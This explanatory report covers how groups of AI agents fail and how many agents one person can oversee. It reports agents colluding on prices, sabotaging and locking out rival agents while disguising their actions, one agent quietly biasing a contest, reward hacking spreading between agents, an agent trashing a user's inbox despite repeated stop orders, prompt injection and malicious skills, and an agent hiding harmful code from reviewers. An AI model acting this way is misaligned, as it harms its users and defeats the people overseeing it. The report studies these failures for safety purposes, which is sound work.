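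Running Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), and the separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had no instructions to search. Within the assigned code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so it is worth using both if the budget allows. A group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

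To test work whose parts depend more on each other, the researchers asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy browser game. Some teams could organise themselves, some had set roles such as artistic direction or play testing, and some had one agent as chief executive.

The games were bad under all three arrangements, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that the chief executive made little difference because it had only a title in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control the list of tasks.

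Newer models did abandon less of their work. In teams of 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but many conflicted, and the agents abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. An owner could have spotted the trouble early by counting the unmerged changes or playing the game for a few minutes.

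### Copies of one model make the same choices

Agents with the same model and similar instructions often act alike, even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on an early version of a game at the same time, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a compiler or a ray tracer. Although they could talk to one another, agents with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

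This becomes damaging when the agents share something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A person watching the traffic would have noticed, but occasional checks would come too late, because a single such program sends 18,000 requests in ten minutes. A request limit in the scaffold would work even when nobody was watching.

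Similar agents can also coordinate when they shouldn't. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product at the same cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. A buyer would see only similar quotes and could easily mistake them for the normal market price.

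Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different backgrounds and often different models. But one person's agents may all run the same model with the same instruction file, which limits how much a second copy can catch when it checks the first. In Huyut's simulated bank, for example, the reviewing copy probably miscounted the 14-day withdrawal period just as the agents did. The examples of identical choices don't compare older and newer models, so they can't show whether the problem is shrinking.

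### Groups that leave out the decisive fact

Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. The researchers ran 400 discussions per model and counted how often a majority voted for the right option.

Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. If four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these discussions helped little. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

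The gym's letter in the contracts example is a small version of this failure, since one sub-agent had the fact that changed another's answer. Such facts can get lost when the scaffold or the agents decide what to pass on. A person following the discussion would probably not notice the omission, because the agents agree and give sensible reasons. Asking each agent what it knows that the others don't might help, but giving one agent all the facts is safer when they fit in its context.

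Agents can also make the opposite error and trust an unreliable source. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted accurate reports, but the agent was not warned that any scout might be unreliable. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic notes that making agents generally more trusting or more suspicious would fix one of these errors and worsen the other.

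### Three agents with incompatible goals

The most serious interference came from three copies of a model working in Claude Code. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) on a shared server. At first, none of them had any information about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised what they were doing. An episode could end with one agent locking out the rest, with all but one giving up, or with a truce. It could also remain unsettled.

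| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, with some truces only after a lockout |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, in some cases after a lockout |

In many truces, the agents apologised in notes, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. Newer models were better at ending the conflict but not reliably better at avoiding it. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

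A truce could also fail the users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents proposed a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. One Rust agent reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to appear to choose measurements that favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* observes that the agents had settled a question that belonged to their users, and that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for.

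Someone watching the server would have seen their version of the program vanish repeatedly, though the disguises could have hidden the cause. Someone who came back after four hours might have found the conflict over and a working program in a language they hadn't asked for. The scaffold was at fault for giving every agent administrator rights on the shared server. The researchers granted those rights and chose the conflicting tasks, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fight in ordinary use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but gives no details.

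*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary conflicts, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order, with simulated users and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four test environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the task, agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

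The remedies depended on the task too. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, having the scaffold block an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running them again.

A single owner can create the same kind of conflict. Suppose the owner asks one session to keep mornings free for writing and another to find a morning dentist appointment. If both can edit the calendar, each may undo the other's changes, because neither has the other's goal in its context.

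### How cheating spreads

Agents working towards the same goal can still lead one another to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies whether agents copy a teammate who cheats by reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

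Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but in most conditions one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing code to fit it. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, and the table combines results from several experiments.

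| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another agent, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated although the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it. Accurately describing how the check worked was apparently enough to weaken an explicit rule.

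Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. None of the code was labelled "accepted". Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of all agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

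Most agents' neighbours started cheating during the experiment rather than being randomly assigned to cheat, so the 44% and 2% figures alone can't prove cause and effect. The tests that changed only the shared record are stronger evidence that agents copy what they see.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Among agents that moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A new session may therefore remove much of the influence, unless the shared record brings it back.

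Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

Some models cheated far more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so newer models aren't necessarily safer. Vaid also cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, which suggests that the ranking depends on the test.

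The shared record and the automatic check caused most of the trouble here. An owner could find the cheat by reading the code, but the results alone would show "accepted" and give no reason to worry. With the 60 contracts, guessing missing dates might spread in the same way if a script accepted one agent's guess. But all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so we don't know how far the effect extends to errands.

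### A researcher's inbox

In late February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began clearing the personal inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue had then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

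The real inbox was much larger than the test inbox and triggered compaction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction at that point. She called it a "rookie mistake" to go straight from the test inbox to the full one (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

*Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* (Landymore) describes Yue's screenshots, which include a message from the agent saying that it would trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it three times to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). She ran to the computer and ended the program. The agent later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Most email services keep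 trashed messages for a while, so the permanent loss may have been much smaller.

Compaction is the most likely explanation, but not a certain one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes and admitted violating it. That answer is weak evidence against compaction, because her question had just put the instruction back into the agent's context.

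The stop messages may have failed for a separate reason. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". Her messages all contained other words, so the scaffold may have treated them as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw also queues messages that arrive while the agent is busy, which could have delayed hers.

Yue noticed in time to interrupt the agent, but she had to reach the machine it ran on to stop it. If she had been away, it could have finished. No model can follow an instruction that the scaffold has removed, though a newer model might write a better summary and a larger context window would postpone compaction. The agent later saved the rule in MEMORY.md, but an approval step in program code would have been safer because it would have held the first deletion until she approved it.

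### Requests from strangers

An agent that reads messages from the public can also lose its owner's property by helping the wrong person. Landymore reports that a researcher on OpenAI's Codex team claimed to have lost $450,000 this way. His OpenClaw agent, which had its own X account and a cryptocurrency wallet, gave all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money.

The agent could both read public replies and spend from the wallet, so the stranger didn't need a technical trick. Because cryptocurrency payments are usually irreversible, a person would have had to stop this one before it was sent. A spending limit or a smaller balance would have reduced the loss whatever the model did.

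Attackers can also hide such requests in an email or a web page, a method called prompt injection. Tom's Hardware mentions that giving an agent access to an inbox like Yue's adds this risk, since one email could let an attacker reach every service connected to the agent.

The owner might not notice anything unusual until the agent had sent a message or changed a file. Newer models' success at spotting the lying scout may not carry over to email, because that test included honest reports that contradicted the lies, and a single email usually comes with nothing to check it against.

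A malicious skill would be harder for the model to recognise than a malicious email, because the scaffold presents an email as outside information but a skill as instructions that the owner chose to install. The skill also stays available in later sessions until the owner removes it. An owner who checks only the short description before installing a skill could miss harmful content in the full text.

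## How many running agents can one person supervise?

Summer Yue had only one agent to watch when it began clearing her inbox, and she still had to run to her computer to stop it. Someone with ten agents has to divide the same attention among all of them. How many that person can supervise depends on what supervising means:

| What the person does | What sets the limit | Rough number of agents |
|---|---|---|
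| Starts them | Money and computing power | Up to 1,000 in one Claude Code workflow |
| Keeps them busy | How often each one needs the person | Two to four for most developers, about a dozen for some |
| Understands their work | Time to read and check it | Three or four, by one developer's estimate |
| Catches a serious error in time | Whether the person checks the right thing | Unknown, since people miss errors even with one agent |

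The evidence is best for keeping agents busy, and nearly all of it comes from programmers or from experiments with robots.

### The fan-out model

Robotics researchers faced this question long before there were AI agents to supervise. They call the number of robots that one person can keep usefully at work the fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long the person must spend on it each time it needs some. The usual formula is:

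fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an owner has agents collecting insurance quotes. Each can work alone for 20 minutes, then needs 4 minutes of the owner's time to answer a question or check a result. While one agent works for 20 minutes, the owner can deal with five others, so the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. A seventh agent would add nothing because the owner would have no time left for it.

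*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of people supervising drones, adds waiting time to the denominator. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each agent in the example waits 2 minutes, the fan-out falls to 20/(4 + 2) + 1, or about 4.3.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
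|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 4 minutes | None | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 4.3 |
| 120 minutes | 40 minutes | None | 4 |
| 120 minutes | 10 minutes | None | 13 |

The last two rows show why an owner can't always run more agents when each one works longer. An agent that works for two hours may return a long report or a large change to a program. If checking it takes 40 minutes, the owner can keep only four such agents busy, fewer than with the 20-minute agents. The owner could keep 13 busy if each check were quick.

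Waiting is also less harmful for some agents than for others. A drone that waits may fly into danger, but an agent that has stopped to ask which excess the owner prefers loses only time. The delay matters more if the agent is still working and has misunderstood the task.

### What the robot experiments found

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) is an early test of the model. It used a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot stays active after a command by the interaction time. People searched mazes for ten targets, with 18 simulated robots available. The controls were the same for three types of robot, and the researchers measured the average number of robots moving.

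| Robot | Fan-out in a crowded maze | Fan-out in a more open maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

In the crowded maze, the most capable robots had 3.5 times the fan-out of the simplest ones. Fan-out was also higher when the work was easier. For the most capable robots, it fell from 5.11 to 3.97 in a test with a smaller display that required scrolling.

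Participants often stepped in before a robot needed them. They redirected robots heading for a dead end and gave short commands when they didn't trust a robot to find its own way. Olsen and Wood had first measured how long robots could run when left alone, which overestimated how long people actually left them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In their study, this distinction predicted fan-out better than the two most common models, which both overestimated it.

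In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve participants each supervised four simulated drones on a military mission. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when their operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the display gave.

The 36% drop came with the most automated display, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another display highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, and its operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, an owner could make the same mistake by rearranging a task board and not noticing that an agent is working from the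 wrong bank statement.

### Interruptions, switching and preparation

The basic formula assumes that agents need attention one after another at regular intervals, but real agents need it at irregular times. Suppose the six agents still average 20 minutes of work and 4 minutes of attention, but both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. A standard queueing calculation then gives about four agents working at any moment, instead of five. An agent that needs the owner waits almost six minutes on average, even though the owner is idle about a fifth of the time.

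A person also can't work at full capacity all day. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Six agents needing attention at regular intervals would keep the owner in the example busy all the time. To stay below 70%, the owner could supervise at most four.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to deal with, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two probably take longer as the number of robots grows. Cummings and Mitchell counted remembering the situation as part of the time it takes to switch between drones, but they couldn't measure it separately, so it's unclear how long it takes. If an agent's owner needs 2 minutes each time to find the right conversation and reread it, the interaction time in the example rises from 4 minutes to 6.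 That lowers the fan-out to 4.3, just as a 2-minute wait would.

Some of the work of supervising an agent comes before it starts. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits in advance and planned jointly with their agents, and they also monitored the agents and reviewed the results. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers at work and identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand and updating reusable instructions. Owners who time only their replies to an agent's questions will therefore overestimate how many agents they can run.

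### Developers with several agents

The most direct evidence about parallel agents comes from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study that began with interviews of 14 developers and research staff who regularly ran several coding agents. Most ran two to four at a time, most commonly three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who sometimes handed 20 small, separate problems to agents in the cloud.

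The developers usually started a second agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They often missed questions and errors from the agents, and would return to a session to find it had been stuck for some time. One developer couldn't remember what they had asked an agent to do in another window.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time, records what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which ones need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, most of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool, and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it.

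| Measure (average) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first three improvements were statistically significant, but those in control and redirection were not. Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool. They knew sooner when an agent needed them, but this didn't make it noticeably easier to judge or correct the agent's work. Nine of the 16 said the tool made results neither easier nor harder to verify. One participant was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely, and another worried about "giving up control".

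Participants also didn't have to review or merge the code, which is a large part of supervision. The researchers checked only that the changes existed and matched the tasks reported as complete. An owner who had to check all six results might have gained less speed from the extra agent.

### How long people leave an agent alone

In ordinary use, most agents seem to have needed attention too often for one person to supervise many at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in early 2026, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. If reading the result and replying also takes 45 seconds, one person can keep only two agents busy, a fan-out of 2.

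By early January, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. The rise was smooth across several model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks were partly responsible. These figures predate Claude Code's "/goal" command, and many users probably leave Claude Code alone for longer with newer models.

People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

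That seems plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. The study can't show how many errors users missed, or how many other agents they were running at the time. People who find agents useful are also more likely to reach 750 sessions, so some of the difference may come from who kept using the product.

Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that it matters how well the user knows the subject. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise in the task and to identify evidence of success, such as passing tests. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language.

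| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and other differences. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to give most of the benefit. The user's profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

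Experts also got more work from each instruction, typically about 12 actions compared with 5 for novices. Much of that gap came from differences in tasks and users, but after adjusting for those, each of the four steps from novice to expert still added 9% more actions, or about 41% in total. If those extra actions are useful, an expert can leave each agent alone for longer. Someone who understands insurance could probably supervise more quote-collecting agents than someone who has to look up what an excess is.

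The ratings may exaggerate the benefit of expertise, because the same model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less knowledgeable.

### Understanding what the agents did

Agents write much faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5. A person trying to read everything couldn't keep up with even one agent writing continuously. In Anthropic's study of expertise, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read.

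Much of that text isn't worth reading, so the owner has to choose what to read. For the insurance quotes, checking the price, the excess and the exclusions against each insurer's own page may be enough. Understanding why an agent rejected a cheaper policy takes longer, and the owner may need to do that only for a few quotes.

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) describes the difference as supervising more agents than one can understand. He usually stops at three or four. For a two-hour session with three agents, he chooses tasks whose results he can review in 30 minutes each. If each agent worked alone for the full two hours, the formula would give a fan-out of 5, higher than his limit. He blames the difference partly on the time needed to recover after switching tasks and partly on constant worry about what may be going wrong elsewhere. He prefers three properly reviewed results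 to six half-supervised ones.

Agents with similar success rates can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each review took ten minutes, 100 tasks would require about six and a half hours of review with the first system and five with the second.

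### Catching a serious error

A person can keep several agents busy and still miss an important mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with just one agent. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks and controlled whether the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made a check fail, or had a defect that passed every check.

Participants readily identified faulty code when they saw a failure, but they often missed the silent defects, even when very confident in their judgment. Many ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and some found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. In earlier interviews with 12 people who regularly used AI, several described checking less after a run of good results. One had started verifying again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

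Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had deliberately inserted harmful code. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted it. The agent was trying to deceive them, so these rates don't apply to ordinary mistakes, but they show that a quick look provides little protection.

A person can still contribute something the agents can't. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents on three experiments. The person caught 12% of the sub-agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made scientific sense. These percentages leave out errors that everyone missed, so the person's true share may be lower.

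The person also made mistakes, mostly slips, poor estimates and misjudgments about how far the work had progressed. In the third experiment, they said the team hadn't collected any data yet, and the lead agent corrected them after looking at the files. An owner with several tasks in progress could easily make the same kind of mistake, for example by telling an agent to start a comparison it has already finished.

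The time available to catch an error also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the results, so someone has to assess the agents' actions as they work. This matters most for actions the owner can't undo. If an agent can cancel a policy within seconds of choosing the wrong one, a check every 20 minutes comes too late, whether the owner has six agents or one. Fan-out doesn't measure this risk, because the agent counts as usefully busy until somebody notices the mistake.

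### Fatigue

The formula also doesn't account for fatigue. Jozefiak ran agents for almost all his work for three or four months, with more than 50 active threads open on some days. In *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First* (Jozefiak, 2026), he describes being more productive than ever and having no mental energy left at the end of the week. Each check was easy, but he had to test, correct or approve something dozens of times a day, usually on a different project each time.

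Others report the same with far fewer agents. Osmani quotes Willison as saying that running four agents in parallel can leave him exhausted by 11 a.m. Another developer ran up to ten and wrote that his brain was "fried" by the end of the day. These enthusiasts chose to write about their experience, so their accounts can't show how common the problem is.

Jozefiak cites a March 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by researchers at the consulting firm BCG. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced what the researchers called "AI brain fry". People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and were 19% more likely to report information overload. The survey relied on self-reports and covered AI tools in general, not agents specifically. People who oversee a lot of AI may also have more demanding jobs, so the survey doesn't show that the oversight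 caused their fatigue.

### Do better tools keep raising the limit?

In March 2026, a developer named Duthu advised running no more than two coding agents at once. Eleven weeks later, he was running up to a dozen and felt less frazzled. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026), he attributes the change to agents getting better at finishing a task alone and to a new view in Claude Code that showed him which agent needed his attention. The view also helped him find old sessions, which had sometimes taken him hours.

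Duthu now thinks the number of agents matters less than the number that need him within the same five minutes, which is rarely more than two. He also keeps finished sessions open until the work has passed review and gone live, so some of the dozen are probably idle.

His experience supports the view that tools keep raising the limit, but some of the work moved to his colleagues. They had more code to review, and he admits that reviewing got worse. His team has added agents that examine the code first, and for simple changes it is starting to check the purpose instead of every line. He doesn't know yet whether this is safe. Someone who works alone has no colleagues to take on the extra reviewing.

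*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes how Groth, who works alone at a small company that makes Mac apps, puts one orchestrator in charge of each product or area of work. The orchestrators start other agents, follow up with them and bring him their questions. Another agent coordinates the orchestrators and sends him a list each morning of what needs a decision. He had tried a similar arrangement for about a month but often had to step into individual conversations. It worked much better after he moved it to Claude Opus 5.5.

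In two weeks, Groth's agents made 5,001 commits (saved sets of changes) across the company's projects. One app received 2,028 of them, more than it had received in the previous five years. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because Groth used to work for a day or more before saving a commit. Neither number measures the quality of the changes.

His method makes it harder to say how many agents he supervises. He talks mainly to a few orchestrators, but they may have dozens of agents below them. In the fan-out formula, this reduces the interaction time per agent, because the orchestrators answer most of the questions. It also means he learns about the work mostly from summaries, which can leave out a detail like the letter that changed the gym contract.

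Another of Groth's apps had 662 sets of changes merged in five days. If he had worked eight-hour days and done nothing but review them, he would have had less than four minutes for each. New agents review them instead. He still calls himself the bottleneck, as Jozefiak does, although both can start far more agents than they could a year ago.

Better models and dashboards have clearly raised how many agents one person can keep busy, as they did for Olsen and Wood's robots. There is much less evidence that they help people understand the work or catch silent errors. Long and colleagues' tool improved speed and awareness but did not measurably improve control, and none of these studies tested whether people supervising several agents catch as many errors as people supervising one. Tools could still help by reducing what a person has to check, but the result would then depend on how good the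 remaining checks are.

An owner can make a rough estimate by timing a few ordinary tasks. If an agent spends 15 minutes extracting dates from a batch of contracts, and checking them against the originals takes 5 minutes, the formula gives 4 agents, before allowing for interruptions or tiredness. Osmani suggests starting with one agent fewer than feels right, and making each agent's task smaller before reducing the number further. He watches for a drop in his confidence in the results he accepts, because a morning can still feel productive after he has stopped checking them carefully.

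## Which approvals, limits and automatic checks make one person's oversight go further?

Ten agents can ask for permission more often than their owner can think about the answers. The owner can reduce the number of decisions by limiting what the agents can do, letting software approve routine actions, or checking results instead of steps. Limits enforced outside the model are the most dependable. In Anthropic's tests, automatic checkers stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but they still miss some, especially after a vague request.

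### One message to a client

Suppose a freelance designer asks an agent to send a client only the total hours for November. The agent builds a spreadsheet from a timesheet that also lists other clients' names and rates, copies those rows by mistake, and tries to send the file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the error isn't visible in the final step.

| Safeguard | Effect on this message | What it misses | Attention it costs |
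|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Without permission to send, the agent can only save a draft | The extra rows, if the owner sends the draft without opening the file | One check per message |
| Sandbox | Stops a command from sending the file if the network is off | A mail connector that runs outside the sandbox | Setup and exceptions |
| Approval prompt | Holds the message until the owner answers | Whatever the prompt doesn't show | Every request |
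| Automatic classifier | Blocks the message if it seems to exceed the request | Errors that don't show in the request or the agent's tool calls | A few difficult cases |
| Review by another agent | Compares the file with the request | Mistakes that both agents make | Reading its findings |
| Log | Shows afterwards how the agent made the file | It prevents nothing | Time to read it |
| Undo | Restores the agent's changes to the timesheet | The message, once it has gone | Little until something goes wrong |

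Restricting what the agent can read would prevent this mistake earlier. If its folder contains only this client's hours, the file can't include anyone else's rates, and the owner has to set up the folder only once.

A sandbox spares the user many decisions because harmless actions can run inside it without approval. Codex's sandbox has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a less strict setup for the company's own staff that allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

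A log is most useful when the scaffold, rather than the agent, records the tool calls, because an agent's own account may be wrong, as it sometimes was in Huyut's simulated bank. Sent messages can't be undone, so the owner could have a script hold outgoing mail for an hour. This helps only if someone checks the mail during that hour.

### Approval fatigue

If ten agents each ask for approval six times an hour, their owner has to make one decision a minute. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such decisions take and how good they are. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, which closely resembled the designer's, an agent was sending raw invoice data to an auditor who should have received only totals.

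| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

At 60 decisions an hour, a person would spend roughly 16 minutes of every hour on the short prompts or 39 on the full log, not counting the time to switch back to other work. The stated consequence was, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The advantage of stating the consequence over showing the log could be due to chance. The fuller prompts also made people slightly more cautious about harmless requests. They approved 92% of them with the first version and 86% with the last.

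These volunteers had nothing to do except judge requests. People who see prompts while working on something else seem to do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command during what 1,053 paid testers thought was an ordinary coding study. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ten agents asking once a minute would reach 50 prompts in less than an hour.

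The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. Those who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner, which could explain part of the decline.

In ordinary use, people approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and by August the company's figure was 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

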